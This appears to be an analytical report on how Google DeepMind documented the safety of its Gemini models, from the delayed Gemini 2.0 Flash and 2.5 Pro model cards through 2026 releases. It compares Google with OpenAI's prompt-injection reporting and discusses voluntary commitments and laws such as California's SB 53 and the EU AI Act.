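The biggest gap concerns dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets rules for testing whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by assisting a cyberattack. The card lists tests under this framework but gives no results. It links to version 2.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind dates to 4 February 2025, so readers cannot tell from the card which of these tests Google had finished before the December launch.

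It is also unclear how well the card describes the model that people used in December. Google said the benchmark results came from the generally available version, which it had updated since the experimental release, but did not say which version the safety scores came from.

The card is of little use to someone building an agent, because it contains no prompt-injection figures and nothing specific to Astra or Mariner. Five weeks later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced its paper on prompt injection, which was far more useful.

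In the card, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with separate reports on dangerous capabilities. But the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), updated on 9 May, described 2.5 Pro as the next step in the 2.0 series and said the next technical report would come after the 2.5 models became generally available. Developers had by then been using the finished version of 2.0 Flash for three months, so a later report could fill gaps in the public record but would come too late to help them decide whether to adopt the model.

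### Most of the anger was about Gemini 2.5 Pro

TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), published on 3 April, reported that neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro had a model card. It also pointed out that Google had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019.

The harshest criticism, however, concerned only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in late March. The AI newsletter Transformer called that release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and complained that Google's announcement never used the word "safety". Its larger objection was that, without published results, outsiders could not know whether Google had tested the model at all, let alone whether it was safe. That objection also applies to the December post, although the post had a whole section on safety.

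Nolan and Kahn (2025) took the complaint to a wider audience in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Google did not answer when they asked whether it had submitted 2.5 Pro to the British or American government's AI safety institute, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to test.

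Google published the card for 2.0 Flash six days after that article and had released one for 2.5 Pro by 17 April. The timing suggests the criticism had some effect, though Google may have planned both cards anyway.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the second card "meager" and part of a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, but said it might have finished them and withheld the results until every user had the model. UK parliamentarians later raised the complaint about 2.5 Pro as well.

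Google took almost 18 weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about three weeks for 2.5 Pro, but critics cared more about the 2.5 Pro delay. Many people considered 2.5 Pro the best model in the world, and if any model had new dangerous capabilities, it was likely to be that one. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a cheaper and faster model. But for prompt injection, a model's rank matters less than how many people connect it to their email and other accounts, and Google was promoting 2.0 Flash for that kind of use.

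### Had Google broken a promise?

The critics relied mainly on two voluntary commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other AI companies promised to publish reports on significant new models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about how it assesses their risks. In 2023, it had also accepted a G7 code of conduct with similar wording.

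Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within the scope of the White House promise, as both Fortune and Transformer argued. The case for including 2.0 Flash is much weaker. Pichai did introduce Gemini 2.0 as "our most capable model yet", and 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on most of the benchmarks in the card. But 1.5 Pro was well ahead on a test of very long documents (82.6% against 70.5%), and Google told 1.5 Pro users to expect only "slightly better quality" if they switched. Epoch AI's ranking also put another model above 2.0 Flash when 2.0 Flash came out. Since 2.0 Flash was therefore not more powerful than the frontier, Google probably did not break this promise with it.

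If the promise did apply, the card would not have fulfilled it:

| What the White House promise required | What Google published in the card |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities | Five relative scores; no results for dangerous capabilities |
| Significant limitations | Over-refusal, preachy tone, false statements and weaknesses in complex reasoning |
| Effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias | Nothing |
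| Results of adversarial testing | A list of the methods used, without results |

It is harder for Google to argue that the Seoul commitments don't apply, because the reporting duties that Fortune and Transformer quote are not limited to models that beat every rival. The commitments do allow a company to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. That exception justifies keeping working attack instructions secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold an overall violation rate, which would be of little use to an attacker.

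Google's best defence is that the quoted passages contain no deadline, so it could argue that a late model card still counts. That may be enough to avoid breaching their wording. However, a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and most of them decide when the model is released.

### Google's replies and the "experimental" label

Google answered the critics in three ways, and its recorded answers are mostly about 2.5 Pro.

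Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had run both development and assurance evaluations on the model before release. This may well be true, and Google wrote in the card for 2.0 Flash that it had tested those models before release too. But the critics wanted to see the results. If Google had the results in time to decide on the release, it could also have published a summary with the release.

After publishing the card for 2.5 Pro, Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Fortune's report of the statement includes no explanation of why.

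The third answer was that 2.5 Pro was experimental and that its card would come later. This has some merit, because an experimental model can change from week to week, and a detailed report on one version may soon be out of date. Google updated 2.0 Flash, for example, between December and February. A company may also need to try a model with a small group before it knows which risks to write about.

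For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the argument is weak because the experimental model was open to the public from the first day. Calling it experimental warned people that it might change, but didn't reduce the number of people exposed to its faults. Google could have published a one-page summary in December and revised it in February. It later did much the same for 2.5 Pro, publishing and updating the model's card while it was still a preview. The experimental label also can't explain the 69 days after general availability, when 2.0 Flash was no longer experimental by Google's own definition.

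The policy also has a loophole. If a card is due only when a model leaves the experimental stage, a company can put its strongest model into public use without ever publishing a card for it. In its list of model cards, Google DeepMind has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes that it released the model "as an experimental model only". But in February 2025 Google called 2.0 Pro its best model so far for coding and complex prompts, and offered it to developers and paying subscribers.

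### What OpenAI published about its agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser much as Mariner did, and published a system card (its name for a longer model card). The card included figures on how often prompt injection worked against the agent, which users need before letting an agent read their email.

Comparing Operator with Mariner is a little unfair to Google, because OpenAI sold Operator to subscribers while Google was still limiting Mariner to trusted testers. A fairer comparison is with 2.0 Flash, which any developer could use to build an agent. Google's documentation for Flash came later and was less detailed than OpenAI's for Operator. OpenAI was not consistent either. It released Deep Research weeks before the tool's system card, and in April 2025 it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

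The companies continued to differ in what they published about prompt injection. The technology news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates for four kinds of agent use and OpenAI published benchmark results for GPT-5.2, while Google said only that Gemini 3 was more resistant than its earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) still has a section on prompt injection.

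### How Google documents its models now

Google's documentation has improved much since April 2025, especially on dangerous capabilities. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was providing more information than in earlier cards, and it published a separate report on the model's frontier-safety tests. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google did not name the outside organisations that had tested the model, so nobody could ask them to confirm its account.

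The 2026 cards are harder to use on their own, because Google often refers readers to an older card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the 3 Pro card for architecture and training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers to the 3 Flash card for training data and known limitations, and to the 3.1 Pro card for risks and safeguards. For frontier safety, Google repeated only the cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash and relied mostly on 3.1 Pro's results, because it judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in this area compared with 3.1 Pro.

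This saves work when two models are nearly the same, but the reader has to trust Google's judgement that they are. Bankston had raised a related worry in 2025, that Google might stop reporting separately on specialised versions of its models, which can behave very differently from the originals.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has the same cross-references as the 2.0 Flash card but much better safety results. A table shows whether the model reached the level that Google's framework treats as critical for each type of severe harm. Google found that 3.7 Flash reached none of these levels, but that it did reach the lower "alert threshold" for cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A comparable table for 2.0 Flash would have answered most of the critics' questions about dangerous capabilities.

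Google still reports everyday safety scores as differences from an earlier model. Text violations, for example, rose 1.17 points from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, though Google says its manual review found that most of the apparent failures were false alarms or minor. Readers can't add up these differences to measure how far Gemini has come since 2.0, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that scores in different model cards are not directly comparable. Google recommends both 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash for agentic work, but neither card has a figure for prompt injection.

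Google now publishes far more safety documentation for its largest models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with sections on outside testing, resistance to misuse and loss of control. The timing was also better. Riley (2026) reported the limited release on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders first*. On 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for everyone in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google updated the model's card and published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The delay between first use and full documentation is easier to defend in this case because only a selected group had the model in the meantime.

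Google may not have kept this up. It released its next widely announced model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), but five days later its list of cards had no entry for Neon. The newest date on the list was 5 November, so Google may have been slow to update the page.

Publishing safety documentation is no longer entirely voluntary. In March 2025 Transformer argued that only regulation would make companies behave responsibly, and reported in the same issue that SB 53, a California bill, had passed a committee. The bill became law that September. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new one, and the largest companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Google did not disclose in the model card how much computing it used to train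 2.0 Flash, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a similar model would be covered.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation on general-purpose models for regulators and to publish a summary of the training data, but the public has no general right to see the safety results. Neither law requires a company to publish how often prompt injection succeeds against its agents.
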